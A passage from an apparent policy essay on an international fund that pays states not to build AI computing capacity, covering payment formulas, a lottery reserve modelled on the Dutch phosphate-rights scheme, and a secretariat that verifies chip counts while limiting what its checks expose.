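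A payer can reduce that difference without rewarding new purchases. It could guarantee each state a minimum based on population or national income, which would help states with no chips. It could also credit chips that a state had ordered and paid a deposit on before the reference date, if the seller confirmed the order. The Dutch scheme refused such claims because they would have cost other farmers too much, but a fund could set aside a fixed share for them in advance and scale the claims down if they exceeded it.

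The Dutch scheme also shows how to reserve something for newcomers. When farmers sell phosphate rights, the state withholds a share and puts it in a "phosphate bank". Under the rules, the bank distributes these rights by lottery to farms with enough land for their own manure, and young farmers get double the chance. Winners can't sell the rights and must return them after five years. An AI fund could hold back 10 per cent of its budget, about $160 million a year in the example, for states that had little or no AI activity on the reference date. If the fund divided this money by lottery or population, buying chips wouldn't increase a state's share.

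These measures increase a late starter's payment but don't let the late starter catch up. A periodic review would make this disadvantage less permanent, but it would also give states a reason to build before each review. The payer can't fully avoid this trade-off, but it can keep the reward for building small by combining the review with a low exponent on chips.

### Who keeps the records, and what each check exposes

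Recipients are unlikely to trust American export records if the United States is also paying them, so another body would have to keep the data. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs. Under this agreement, a jointly governed technical secretariat would receive narrowly defined records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. A restraint fund could use a similar body, with staff from paying and receiving states.

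Each chip needs a single entry in the secretariat's register, so that two states can't claim it. The Dutch scheme registers farmland through the same electronic system that pays farm subsidies, which prevents two farms from claiming the same plot. Serial numbers could do the same for accelerators. The secretariat could then compare its totals with Epoch AI's databases, though these databases share some inputs, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch's data on more than 180 accelerators would also help convert chip counts into H100e.

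Each check reveals something besides the number of chips:

| Check | What it establishes | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' records | Model, number and date of sale | Customers and prices |
| Customs records | Arrivals and re-exports | Trade routes and suppliers |
| Electricity bills | Whether a site is running | Outages and the pace of work |
| Site visits | Whether the chips exist | Layout, networks and any military use |
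| Usage logs | What the chips are doing | How a laboratory trains its models |

According to War on the Rocks, a monitor who checks whether a training run stays under a limit could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Setting a baseline is less intrusive because it requires only the number, type and ownership of chips on one day. The fund needs no usage logs unless the same body also enforces the ban on frontier training. An old count also reveals less than a current one, since 18-month-old figures cover perhaps a quarter of the present stock.

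How much uncertainty to accept is a political choice. War on the Rocks reports that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Payment gives a state more reason to admit inspectors. If a state still refuses site visits, the fund could credit it only for chips that sellers' records confirm.

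The article suggests separating the answer an inspector needs from the secrets around it, so that the inspected state can check what the inspectors collected and kept. For a restraint fund, the secretariat could give the payer only each state's final index, which would protect commercial secrets and the index's weights. But stored records can reveal more as analysis improves. Monthly power data that look harmless today might later show when a state's laboratories ran their largest experiments, so the secretariat should delete the detailed records once the appeal period ends.
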